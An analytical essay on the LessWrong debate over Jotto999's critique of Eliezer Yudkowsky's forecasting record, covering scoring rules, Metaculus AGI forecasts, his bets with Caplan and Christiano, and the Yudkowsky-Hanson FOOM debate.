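# How LessWrong answered Jotto999's critique of Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecasting record

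## What the post claimed and what it asked for

LessWrong is a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Its founder, the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, has argued for about two decades that machines more capable than people could wipe out humanity. On 20 May 2022, a pseudonymous forecaster, Jotto999, published *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* there. Jotto999 had made predictions on 1,114 questions on Metaculus, a website where people put probabilities on future events. In the essay, Jotto999 accused Yudkowsky of implying that he predicted AI better than other people did, while never making forecasts that anyone could check.

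The post opens with an imaginary financial pundit who keeps warning that something bad is brewing in the markets and that a recession may follow, but adds that nobody can know when recessions will come. Whenever share prices fall, the pundit reminds everyone of the warning and takes the credit. Because the warning has no date, a calm year does not refute it.

Jotto999 then set out what a forecaster must do to deserve a reputation. The forecaster must pre-register forecasts by publishing them before the outcome is known, word them so clearly that people agree afterwards whether the event happened, and include numbers. There must also be enough forecasts to rule out luck or selective memory of the successes. Jotto999 argued that Yudkowsky had no forecasting track record by this standard, and that people who mock scored forecasts should first publish their own.

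### How a forecast gets a score

Metaculus was the obvious place to do so. Anyone can sign up and enter a probability on a question such as whether the United States and China will be at war before 2035. Each question has resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the outcome, and the site combines all the entries into a Community Prediction, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. Users compete for scores rather than trading contracts as they would on a prediction market.

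The Brier score is a common measure of forecasting accuracy. In the notation of *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), it is (Y − q)², where q is the probability the forecaster gave, and Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events, and seven of them happen. Each of the seven scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, each of the other three scores (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49, and the average is 0.21. This forecaster is calibrated, because events given 70% happened 70% of the time. A forecaster who gave 90% to the same ten events would average 0.25. Anyone can get that score by answering 50% every time, so overconfidence cancelled the benefit of what the second forecaster knew about the events.

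Metaculus bases its own scores on the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Confident mistakes lower this score severely. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a wrong answer at 99% scores −4.6 and one at 99.9% scores −6.9. Under both rules, forecasters get their best average result by stating what they really believe. When a question asks for a date, the forecaster draws a probability curve over possible dates, and the score depends on the curve's height at the date the event occurs. Someone who is very unsure can draw a wide, low curve.

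A scorer can't apply these formulas to a warning that trouble is brewing, because it contains no q and, unless someone has defined "trouble", no agreed Y. A score on a single question would not settle much, since a poor forecaster can get lucky once. Metaculus advises that scores become interesting only over many questions, which is the reason for the fourth requirement.

Agreeing on Y is harder than it looks when the event is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Jotto999 had heard several effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good, say that AGI would be so dramatic that everyone would know it had arrived. Jotto999 replied that even Metaculus's AGI question, which had written criteria, was too ambiguous to resolve until the forecaster Matthew Barnett proposed fixes. Casual predictions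 about AGI are far vaguer than that question, and years can pass before anyone notices that they meant nothing.

### What Yudkowsky had said

The evidence against Yudkowsky began with two tweets about a Metaculus question on "weakly general AI". The question asks when a single system will be able to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and play video games, among other tasks. For about a year the community median, the middle value of users' combined forecast, had drifted around the 2040s. Then in one week of April 2022 it dropped to 2033. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) linked the drop to the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and a paper on a model called Chinchilla, which suggested that developers had been training their systems inefficiently.

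Yudkowsky responded on 18 April. He wrote that to be "a slightly better Bayesian" is to spend your life watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". He said the better Bayesian had already made those updates six years earlier, and could spend the remaining years on "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect". He also wondered whether a Metaculus forecast of what this forecast would look like in three years "would be saner", and asked, "Is Metaculus reflective, does it know what it's doing wrong?"

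The sarcasm rests on an argument from probability theory. A Bayesian revises beliefs in proportion to the evidence, and one who has already accounted for all the available evidence cannot predict which way the next revision will go. If a group can foresee that its forecast dates will keep getting earlier, it should move them earlier now.

Metaculus was already running a question close to the one he described. In July 2020 it had asked what date top forecasters would give, as of July 2022, for the first AGI (Metaculus, 2020). The median forecast of the 81 participants was May 2035. The answer turned out to be June 2030, earlier than the range that held the middle half of their probability, so on that question the crowd did make the error Yudkowsky complained of. But the question stayed open until 26 April 2022, eight days after his tweet, and he would have had a scored success if he had entered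 an earlier date.

Alexander pointed out that many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus also read LessWrong. Earlier in April, Yudkowsky had alarmed the forum with a post announcing that he now expected AI to kill probably everyone. Alexander wondered whether the panic had contributed to that month's fall in the median, but did not know. If it had, the fall Yudkowsky saw was partly a reaction to his own post.

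The second tweet came on 12 May, after the AI company DeepMind presented Gato, a single system that could both handle language and play games. The median again moved sharply earlier. "What strange inputs other people require instead of the empty string," Yudkowsky wrote, using the programmers' term for text with no characters. He meant that people could have reached the same conclusion without new information, instead of waiting for "an obvious whack on the head that would predictably arrive later". He ended, "I didn't update off this." The median has since moved earlier still. By August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) listed 1,674 forecasters, with a median of April 2027.

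Jotto999 objected that neither tweet gave Yudkowsky's own date or probability. Readers could tell that he thought the crowd was too slow, but not whether he would have said 2024 or 2032, so they could not compare him with the people he was mocking.

Two more quotations came from a discussion with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had offered to bet with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky claimed that, judged by later history, he "came off better than Robin Hanson in our FOOM debate". Hanson is an economist, and their 2008 debate was about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky also claimed that his early view of AGI's importance had held up better than the views of early effective altruists. He listed other people's bold successes, including DeepMind's Demis Hassabis predicting that he could build a program to master the board game Go. He said Christiano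 did not need a bet to "start producing a track record like this" and could simply say what he found "bold and predictable about the next 5 years".

Jotto999 saw these as opinions formed after the event, and thought the advice to Christiano came from someone who had no meaningful record either. The complaint depends on the strict meaning of "track record", but Yudkowsky was clearly using the phrase to mean a history of good calls made in words.

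### His reasons for not naming years

Yudkowsky had explained his silence on dates in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 essay written as a dialogue. It mainly criticised a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy that put the median arrival of transformative AI at around 2050. When a character asks whether his own dates are earlier, Yudkowsky replies that naming particular years is "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He has not turned his intuitions into probabilities "for fear that my verbalized probabilities will be stupider than my intuitions". He adds that thinking about AGI dates is bad for mental health, and that other people may cope with it less well than he does. But he concedes that his behaviour seems to reveal a median "well before 2050".

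That concession shows the problem with not giving a number. Opinion has since moved toward Yudkowsky's view. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review of the Open Philanthropy report, puts the current range of opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s and describes a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible. Yudkowsky was right about the direction, but "well before 2050" fits two very different forecasts, a median of 2026 and a median of 2040, about equally well.

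Jotto999 quoted only this passage, but the same essay contains a better defence elsewhere. Yudkowsky argues that the timing of an event is much harder to predict than the event itself. Someone could foresee a global pandemic without being able to say, even in October 2019, that it would begin the next month. He admits that he must have some implicit probability distribution, but does not expect it to be any good. The imaginary pundit says much the same about recessions, and may be right. The pundit's fault is taking credit for the timing afterwards, and the tweets come close to doing that when they mock other people for moving their dates too late.

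### The answers to three excuses

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders had said that he might not have time for forecasting, which is demanding work. Jotto999 replied that Yudkowsky was the one claiming to be more accurate, on the subject Yudkowsky called the most important of the age, and that he seemed to be following the news anyway. In the comments, Jotto999 said Yudkowsky only had to drag the sliders on the question page until the curve looked about right, then submit it or post a screenshot.

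That is a fair answer for one forecast, but a record that meets the fourth requirement takes much longer. Metaculus leaves a prediction standing until its author changes it and averages the score over the life of the question, so a forecaster who never updates competes with people who do. Jotto999 had never updated most of those 1,114 predictions, and gave this as one reason for a weak average score per question. A curve for the arrival of AGI can be drawn quickly but may take years to resolve. It would have made Yudkowsky's view clear at once, but only a batch of shorter-term questions could have shown soon whether he was good at forecasting.

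On mental health, Jotto999 answered that Yudkowsky had been telling people for years that they were doomed, and linked to an example that the essay called fearmongering. Someone trying to spare readers distress would give a transparent and level-headed assessment. Alexander's account of the April panic gives this some support, because he thought Yudkowsky's announcement contained nothing new about dates and had hit people so hard because of its emotional framing. Jotto999 answered the fear that spoken probabilities would be worse than silent intuitions by citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies the accuracy of forecasters and has found that they improve with practice. A person who never tests an intuition also can't know whether it is any good.

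The last excuse was that success on short-term questions is no evidence of skill on long-term ones. Jotto999 asked readers to imagine two groups, one well calibrated on three-year questions about AI and one not. Both might do no better than chance over thirty years, but anyone who did better would more likely come from the calibrated group, and the other group could easily do worse than chance. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on no data, and Jotto999 acknowledged in the comments that nobody knows how far the skill carries over. It gives a reason to prefer forecasters with good short-term scores when all else is equal, but it doesn't establish how much those scores should count against, for example, twenty years of thinking about the subject.

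Jotto999 did not give much weight to those years, arguing that expertise in a field usually adds little to forecasting accuracy, and perhaps even less when the expert is famous. Jotto999 saw two ways to become credible on AI timelines. Good general forecasters can study AI, or AI experts can start making scored forecasts and see how calibrated they are. Jotto999 asked Yudkowsky to do the second by opening a public Metaculus profile and submitting forecasts there before he mocked anyone else's.

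Though critical, the essay from the start gave Yudkowsky "great credit" for a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, on the principle that betting discourages empty talk. After reading the comments, Jotto999 added a mention of Yudkowsky's bet with Christiano, linked to Christiano's mixed verdict on the Hanson debate, and softened one charge by changing "claimed" to "implied".

A copy of the page saved some years later shows 112 comments and 339 karma, a score based on users' votes. Many commenters shared the irritation with Yudkowsky's tone. Those who wholly or partly defended him pointed to the bets he had made, argued that he deserved credit for predictions he had put into words, or objected that Jotto999 had treated him unfairly.

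## The bets cited in Yudkowsky's defence

A bet meets some of the standards Jotto999 set for forecasts, because two people fix the terms in advance and the odds put bounds on the probability each of them assigns. Commenters who thought the essay underrated Yudkowsky cited a handful of bets and one investment. Most of these are weaker evidence about his forecasting than they first appear, and he had lost some of the bets.

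### The end of the world by 2030

The essay itself praised Yudkowsky's bet with Bryan Caplan, and a commenter called lc described it as a substantial prediction. Caplan (2017) published the terms, which Yudkowsky had written. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world had ended. If AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface.

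If the world survives, the bet is a loan. The debt doubles in real terms over roughly thirteen years, or 5.5% a year above inflation. Caplan described his own side as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level, and the economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan. So although each man seems to be risking $100, the bet doesn't imply that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom within thirteen years at about 50%.

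Whether Yudkowsky should expect to profit from the bet depends heavily on the interest rate. Let r be the real rate at which he could otherwise borrow or invest, and p his probability that AI ends the world before he has to repay Caplan in 2030. By then the $100 is worth 100(1 + r)¹³ to him, and he expects to repay 200(1 − p). He comes out ahead on average if p is greater than 1 − (1 + r)¹³/2. If r is zero, p must be above 50%. At 2% it must be above about 35%, and at 5.5% he comes out ahead even if p is zero. Someone who used Caplan's money to pay off a credit card with a higher real rate could therefore profit without believing that AI might end the world.

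The LessWrong commenter DirectedEvolution argued that nobody can read a person's confidence from the odds of a bet on an apocalypse. Caplan had told DirectedEvolution by email that these were the best odds he could get from Yudkowsky, but DirectedEvolution still thought it best to treat the bet as just for fun. Jotto999 agreed that the bet gave very little information.

Yudkowsky had said something similar in 2017, in a comment under Caplan's announcement. Caplan had never lost a public bet, while Yudkowsky had just lost two, each for several thousand dollars. Yudkowsky therefore proposed, half joking, to exploit Caplan's streak by having him bet that the world would survive. He warned that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", but allowed that people might draw conclusions from his gut feeling that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for.

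His two losses were bets that Donald Trump would lose the 2016 election and that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo would lose its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Both times he was on the same side as the superforecasters of the Good Judgment Project, a group selected for accuracy. The AlphaGo loss bears on his April 2022 tweet about updating six years before everyone else. Zack M. Davis, commenting on Jotto999's essay, took the tweet to mean that AlphaGo had convinced Yudkowsky in 2016 that deep learning worked. If Davis is right, Yudkowsky changed his mind after losing thousands of dollars on the opposite view, so he needed obvious evidence to update, as Metaculus did, though he updated earlier.

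Another commenter under Caplan's post said they had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. In return, Yudkowsky would owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody built an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survived it. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of this happening is 1%. These odds are more informative than Caplan's, but they concern how deadly such an AI would be, not when it will arrive, which was the subject of the tweets.

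A doom bet can give information about timing if its deadline is close. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that Greg Colburn had accepted the same terms, taking $250 in exchange for an inflation-adjusted $500 in 2030. Caplan noted that nobody else had tried to bet with him on this since 2017. Colburn's debt doubles in less than four years, which is a real interest rate above 19%. By the same algebra, the bet makes sense for someone who could borrow at 5.5% only if they put the chance of doom above about 38%. Yudkowsky's bet, made nine years earlier, did not require that belief.

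### The Mathematical Olympiad

Garrett Baker agreed with most of the essay but objected that it left out a bet Yudkowsky had made with Paul Christiano. Baker thought Jotto999 had known about the bet, and suspected Jotto999 of picking out Yudkowsky's worst remarks. Jotto999 agreed that leaving the bet out was wrong and added it, but pointed out that Yudkowsky had declined to bet in the comment the essay quoted.

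The bet concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. In November 2021, during a long discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano, someone mentioned that Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025. Yudkowsky replied that his own probability was at least 16%. Christiano looked up past problems and medal thresholds and settled on 8%. Yudkowsky had therefore thought a Metaculus forecast too low and given his own number, doing once what Jotto999 asked of him in the essay six months later.

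Christiano (2022) wrote down the terms the following February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest earned gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano also gave a 4% probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, but Yudkowsky gave no estimate for that.

Christiano set the stakes in "epistemic credit", meaning how much more readers should trust the winner. Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano gave it 8%, so a gold medal would produce a likelihood ratio of 0.16/0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, or one bit. A failure would produce a ratio of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. A reader who had trusted them equally would favour Yudkowsky two to one after a gold medal, but barely change their view after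 a failure. Christiano stood to gain so little because both men expected AI to fail.

One commenter thought even this was much too generous to the winner, and suggested ratios of 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano agreed that the calculation was an unreasonable rule for readers and moved it to a footnote. The bet compared what each man had concluded after at most a few hours' thought, but people wanted to know whose overall view of AI was right.

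The terms of the bet were also unclear. Yudkowsky had written that the capability would exist "by end of 2025", but Christiano meant an AI that existed before that July's contest. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, Christiano explained what would make him concede. The AI had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours and solve enough of them completely, with no partial credit. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He asked Yudkowsky how he would judge the result. Shortly before the 2025 contest, traders put the chance of gold at 45%.

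Yudkowsky won the bet, and the gap did not affect the outcome. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35, exactly the threshold for gold, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). The contest's president confirmed Google's score, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs. According to a later comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the Manifold market resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

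Neither system solved the sixth and hardest problem, so Christiano was right to doubt that AI would do so in time. Yudkowsky beat Christiano on the medal, but neither man had expected it. Yudkowsky's 16% gives a Brier score of 0.71 and Christiano's 8% gives 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. One event can't show that either man is badly calibrated, since things with a 16% chance sometimes happen, but the most Yudkowsky can claim from this one is that his forecast was closer than Christiano's.

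The forecasts Mowshowitz quotes offer some support for Yudkowsky's complaint that crowds are slow to update. The median predicted date for an AI gold medal was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, and 2026 by July 2024. Yudkowsky had mocked this kind of steady movement in one direction, and this time he had put a higher probability on record near the start of it.

Christiano had warned in a comment on Jotto999's essay that the result would be "mostly noise", though "not nothing". He had never worked on automated theorem proving and was testing an intuition about how hard the problems were. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods, so a medal would not show whose theory of intelligence was better. In his comment on the Manifold market, written before the 2025 contest, he added that people tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field, and that Yudkowsky had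 picked the number he most disagreed with. But he also admitted that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so part of his miss was about AI progress.

The choice of problems added more noise. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, the five problems that both systems solved were all significantly easier than the hardest one a specialised Google system had solved in 2024, and the sixth was significantly harder. Each system needed all five for gold. The third problem was unusually easy for its position, and more than 15% of the human contestants solved it. If it had been harder, both companies might have been left with silver.

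The medal still matters as evidence about AI. Christiano had said in advance that a gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a very sudden leap in AI's abilities, from 30% to perhaps 50%, or by somewhat less if the hardest problem went unsolved. That would bring him closer to Yudkowsky on one of their main disagreements. The noise affects the narrower question of how much more to trust Yudkowsky's next forecast because he said 16% when Christiano said 8%.

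### Lost bets and a well-timed purchase

Another commenter, niplav, checked a public registry of bets and found two that Yudkowsky had lost and none that he had won. Yudkowsky's Metaculus profile had no resolved predictions. Another user, philh, added that one of the lost bets was at even odds, and that in the other Yudkowsky had staked 1 against the writer Gwern's 20.

The odds of the bets matter more than how many were won. At even odds, a bettor needs to think the chance of winning is above 50%, so losing is evidence against that belief. Staking 1 to win 20 makes sense for anyone who puts the chance above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Someone who correctly put it at 10% would be right to bet, yet would lose nine times out of ten. The same caution applies to Caplan's perfect record. One reader of his post remarked that Caplan's skill lay in finding people willing to make bad bets.

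In a later discussion, Jotto999 said that an early draft of the essay had considered Yudkowsky's bets, "several of which he's lost". Jotto999 left them out partly because of trouble staying focused and partly to keep the essay on its general point. Jotto999 thought bets were less informative than Metaculus forecasts but better than nothing. This weakens Baker's suspicion, because although mentioning the Christiano bet would have helped Yudkowsky, the essay also left out losses that would have made him look worse, and those were the only bets with results in May 2022.

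Peter McCluskey cited a success from outside the registry, Yudkowsky's purchase of stocks on 23 March 2020, the day the market hit its low for the year. It was Yudkowsky's only attempt to time the market that McCluskey knew of. Jotto999 called this good but said it added little to a forecasting record, and later asked why anyone other than Yudkowsky should have to collect his predictions. Jotto999 was right that it adds little. The purchase suggests that Yudkowsky correctly thought shares were too cheap, but hitting the exact day was surely luck. McCluskey gave no probability for it, and nobody can tell from a single remembered trade how many others went badly.

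Yudkowsky has since given some numbers on Manifold. By one commenter's account, he has bet at up to 40% that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030. That is much closer to what Jotto999 wanted than the tweets were, because other people can compare it with their own estimates. But it has the same weakness as the Caplan bet, because if AI did wipe out humanity, no one would be alive to use the winnings.

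### Why he made so few

The commenter lc argued that publishing dates for AGI is "a lose-lose situation" for someone who campaigns on AI safety. If the date is right, everyone is dead and nobody gives the forecaster credit. If it is too early, opponents use it to portray the forecaster as a crank, the public stops listening, and AGI arrives five years later anyway.

A user called swarriner gave two replies, which got about twice as many votes. swarriner argued that Yudkowsky's name was already synonymous with AI doom, so being vague about dates would not protect him from looking foolish. swarriner also found it frustrating that Yudkowsky, who had built his reputation on intellectual openness, wanted people to take him seriously without being equally open to rebuttal. Adam B added that a concrete forecast might persuade more people to work on the problem, which would be worthwhile even if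 their work then made the forecast wrong.

The lose-lose argument has some force for predictions of doom, which can damage a forecaster's reputation but never repair it, since nobody would be left to credit a correct one. It has much less force for questions about what AI will do in the next few years, such as the Olympiad bet, which Yudkowsky won publicly. The argument also doesn't excuse mocking people who publish dates. Even lc did not defend that, and wrote elsewhere under Jotto999's essay that Yudkowsky's failure to forecast on Metaculus "says a lot", because regular predictions would put more of his reputation at risk than losing a thousand dollars would.

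Christiano gave a more practical explanation under the essay, writing that it had been "quite hard" to agree on even one bet. He thought people who settle terms quickly know they have probably overlooked some reason why their position is silly. Other people will also bring up a loss against the loser more readily than the winner can boast about a win, and each side accepts only the bets on which it suspects the other has made a mistake.

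Another difficulty in finding a second bet was that Yudkowsky and Christiano expected similar things in the years when a bet could pay out, although they disagreed deeply about what would happen in the end. Yudkowsky listed events that he thought likelier under Christiano's view of the future than under his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, or a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano replied, under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, that he did not expect to see many such programmers, or that much spending before the dangers of AI reached a crisis. He was willing to bet that the world economy would grow very fast before the end of the world, but Yudkowsky could hardly have won that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

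That explains the shortage of bets between them better than any reluctance on Yudkowsky's part, since Christiano was eager to bet and still found only one. It does not explain Yudkowsky's empty Metaculus profile, because he could forecast there without finding someone who disagreed and accepted the terms. When he decided that 8% was too low for the Olympiad, he could have entered his own forecast on the site the same day.

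## Whether predictions without numbers deserve credit

Yudkowsky stated most of his expectations about AI without numbers, so his defenders had to argue that such predictions deserve some credit. The commenters mainly tested this argument on his debate with Robin Hanson and on the two tweets about Metaculus.

### The debate with Robin Hanson

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so fast that it would be far smarter than anything else in the world within weeks or hours. Hanson expected many AIs and their owners to trade improvements, so the economy would speed up as a whole. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of about 700 pages of their arguments, Hanson also thought the first human-level machine intelligence was slightly more likely to be an "em" (a scanned human brain running on a computer) than a program written by people.

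Daniel Kokotajlo, who makes his own forecasts about AGI, agreed that Yudkowsky's side of the debate had aged better. As he remembered it, most people at the time thought that AGI would never matter or was 50 to 100 years away, while Yudkowsky said it was important and coming sooner than they expected. By 2022, ems looked unlikely to come first, and AGI looked more likely in the 2020s or 2030s than in the 2060s or 2070s. But Kokotajlo admitted that most claims on both sides were about things that had not happened yet.

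Zack M. Davis gave the more specific example of Hanson's prediction that AI would be able to use Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Language models learned from ordinary writing and didn't need Cyc. Hanson gave no probability, so his prediction doesn't meet Jotto999's demand for numbers. But it does meet the demand for clear wording, because he said which would come first and people can agree that he was wrong.

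Few claims in the debate are that clear. Davis warned that when people judge in hindsight whose worldview was "less surprised" by events, they can rationalise the answer almost as easily as they rationalised the worldview.

Paul Christiano gave a mixed verdict in what became the most upvoted comment under the essay. He thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on how soon AI would make progress, and had done unusually well in expecting general methods to beat ones built for a single field. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability, and concluded from their answers that AI would take about 300 years. One researcher, Melanie Mitchell, reported 5% progress in 20 years on reasoning by analogy, which at a constant pace means 400 years in total. Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell used, and it got only one wrong.

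Christiano thought other parts of Yudkowsky's view looked bad, and that they were about equally important. Yudkowsky had imagined a small group building an AI that took over the world. By 2022 AI projects cost billions of dollars, and Christiano thought nine people doing this looked "even more improbable and crazy" than it had in 2008. He also thought Yudkowsky had been wrong to expect AI to pass quickly from mediocre to excellent human performance. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated the distance between the two, though he noted that AI covered it in less than 7% of the field's 75-year history.

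Jotto999 added a link to Christiano's comment to show that Yudkowsky was not the unambiguous winner of his debate with Hanson, and the comment does show that. But further down the same thread, Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky's view seemed better than Hanson's on their overall disagreements in 2008. Yudkowsky had claimed only to have come off better than Hanson, so Christiano agreed with the sentence that Jotto999's essay objected to. Christiano's comment better supports a narrower complaint, that nobody can turn the debate into a measure of Yudkowsky's accuracy.

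The user habryka, who helps build LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released the language model GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3. He guessed that nine of them could have made 80% as much progress. Christiano replied that fewer than ten people had made GPT-2, but that it was very far from taking over the world and projects were getting bigger. When habryka suggested that a small team might pull ahead by using AI coding tools, Christiano said that a team that used such a tool to become three times as productive was closer to Hanson's story than to Yudkowsky's. They also disagreed about what Yudkowsky's story required. Christiano took it to mean an AI that would soon produce more than the rest of the world combined, while habryka thought an AI that killed nearly everyone with a cheap bioweapon would fit it too.

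Christiano concluded that this kind of discussion was unproductive and mostly supported Jotto999's point that people should predict something definite. Ten months later Davis cited OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4, which had 290 names, though some of them worked in areas such as law and product management. habryka accepted this as "definitely counterevidence" and said he had become less confident in small teams over the past year, but still expected many small groups to be less than 12 months behind the leaders. So an informal prediction can teach people something when its author is willing to say what counts against it, as habryka was, but readers can't rely on every pundit to do that.

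*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* went through the claims one at a time and asked whose readers would have been more surprised by the following 15 years. Yudkowsky won on Cyc and, by a smaller margin, on AI arriving before ems. Hanson won on whether AI designs would become more alike and share improvements, and on the importance of computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer, but from 2012 to 2020 developers doubled the computing power of their training runs about every six months. The review put Hanson slightly ahead overall, but said other readers might call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson.

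Even this careful scoring left room for dispute, for example over whether AIs could easily share what they had learned. The review scored that claim for Hanson because engineers now routinely reuse parts of one neural network in another. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored what seems to be the same claim for Yudkowsky because developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything. Both observations are partly true, and Hanson and Yudkowsky never specified in the debate how much reuse would count as easy sharing.

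The review also shows that people can remember a prediction as better than it was. Yudkowsky later recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", and took GPT-3's success as support for that argument. The reviewer searched the text of the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find the argument. Yudkowsky had made a related claim, that an AI with roughly human ability in a field such as biology research could learn many other jobs. That claim was less specific than what he remembered and did not address how simple the AI's design would be.

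Yudkowsky's expectation that real AI would come from a small group is still open to debate. In 2025 the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a small group could still discover a new kind of AI that needs perhaps one gaming graphics card to reach human level. He also wrote that Christiano had called Yudkowsky's expectation a failed prediction. A reader checked and disagreed. Christiano had said that Yudkowsky predicted wrongly about the Higgs boson, which physicists later found, and had separately mentioned Yudkowsky's "view" that real AI would come from a small group. Byrnes changed his wording to say that Christiano had treated the view as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement. The correction matters because a prediction about who will build the first real AGI can look less and less likely for years without having failed.

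### The tweets as a successful prediction

Yudkowsky answered the essay himself and defended the tweets as a forecast. In April he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years, and he said this was an implicit prediction that it would move again within that time. In May it moved about as far again in the same direction. He called this "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one", and criticised Jotto999 for not mentioning it. But he admitted that it was "not a good look" to have understated his position once again.

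Eli Tyre's reply got more than twice as many votes. Tyre pointed out that if the median hadn't moved for three years, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question or, more likely, everyone would have forgotten the tweet. That is a serious problem, because readers would hear about the prediction only if it came true. Still, anyone who read the April tweet could see which way Yudkowsky thought the dates would move. That should count as a prediction, but readers have to allow for similar forgotten hints that didn't come true.

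Jotto999 also objected that Yudkowsky treated the new median as the reality against which to judge his view, when the question resolves only once an AI passes the tests in its resolution criteria. If no AI passed them until 2045, the crowd would have moved away from the truth in 2022, and Yudkowsky would have correctly predicted its mistake.

The commenter artifex granted that Yudkowsky had made a correct prediction but argued that it deserved little credit. artifex gave an 80% chance that the median on "the general AI question" would fall by five years at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would rise by five years at some point in the same period. Both could come true if the median swung widely, and both did. The median was June 2036 in July 2022, rose to July 2043 by September, and had fallen to March 2038 when artifex returned to the thread.

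Yudkowsky would earn little credit under the arithmetic Christiano used for the Olympiad bet. Suppose he had been certain of a five-year fall within three years, and an ordinary Metaculus user had given it 80%. The likelihood ratio in his favour would then be 1/0.8 = 1.25, compared with 2 for the Olympiad medal. The second fall came within a month, which would have surprised more people, but Yudkowsky can't claim credit for the speed because he had tweeted about a three-year period.

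One weakness in artifex's demonstration is that its dates look too late for the question Yudkowsky had mocked, where the median had already fallen to 2033 by April 2022. They probably come from another Metaculus question about AGI. The median on the question he mocked has kept moving earlier, as he expected. Artifex's argument doesn't explain that away, because it shows only that a single large fall is poor evidence of foresight.

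artifex even agreed that Metaculus medians move in predictable ways, and listed worse faults. The median on one question would contradict the median on another, and the current forecast gave a 4% chance that AGI already existed. But the forecasters were nearly all unpaid, and only 601 of them had more than 1,000 points, a total that one user had reached with predictions on just six questions. They knew about many of the inconsistencies and lacked the time to fix them. Spotting one therefore did not make Yudkowsky a better forecaster than they were. artifex suggested that he enter one of the site's tournaments with cash prizes and win it.

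David Johnston, a forecaster on the question, moved his date from 2034 to 2026 because DeepMind's Gato combined language and games in a single system. He explained that he had thought AI could soon handle both, but doubted that anyone would bother to combine them, since researchers might never find the combination exciting. The crowd's date had been 2042 when his was 2034, so he had also thought the crowd's forecast too late, and had put the difference at eight years.

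Kokotajlo thought Yudkowsky was right about Gato, because DeepMind had only combined components that researchers had published over the previous few years. That is a good reason not to change one's mind about what AI can do. But forecasters on the Metaculus question also had to guess when somebody would build the particular system it described, and Gato was new information about that. Yudkowsky's "I didn't update off this" may have been a sensible response about AI's capabilities, but Metaculus was also scoring people on timing.

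### The wider case for words

MondSemmel, another commenter, thought the two sides had different ideas of good reasoning. Yudkowsky wanted people to be good Bayesians, who have an accurate model of the world and act on it, whether or not anyone else can check their forecasts. Jotto999 wanted public forecasts that met the essay's four requirements. MondSemmel thought it made little sense to criticise Yudkowsky for failing a standard he had never accepted, and argued that he could be judged by how events turned out, without a website to score him. In support, MondSemmel said that Yudkowsky had founded the community and had been decades ahead of most people in worrying about AI.

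Jotto999 asked how anyone could know they were being a good Bayesian without being scored. On achievements, Jotto999 compared Yudkowsky to Elon Musk, who has done extraordinary things but is famous for missing his own deadlines. MondSemmel answered that someone who keeps succeeding must be forecasting something correctly. The user TAG replied that success can also lead to more success.

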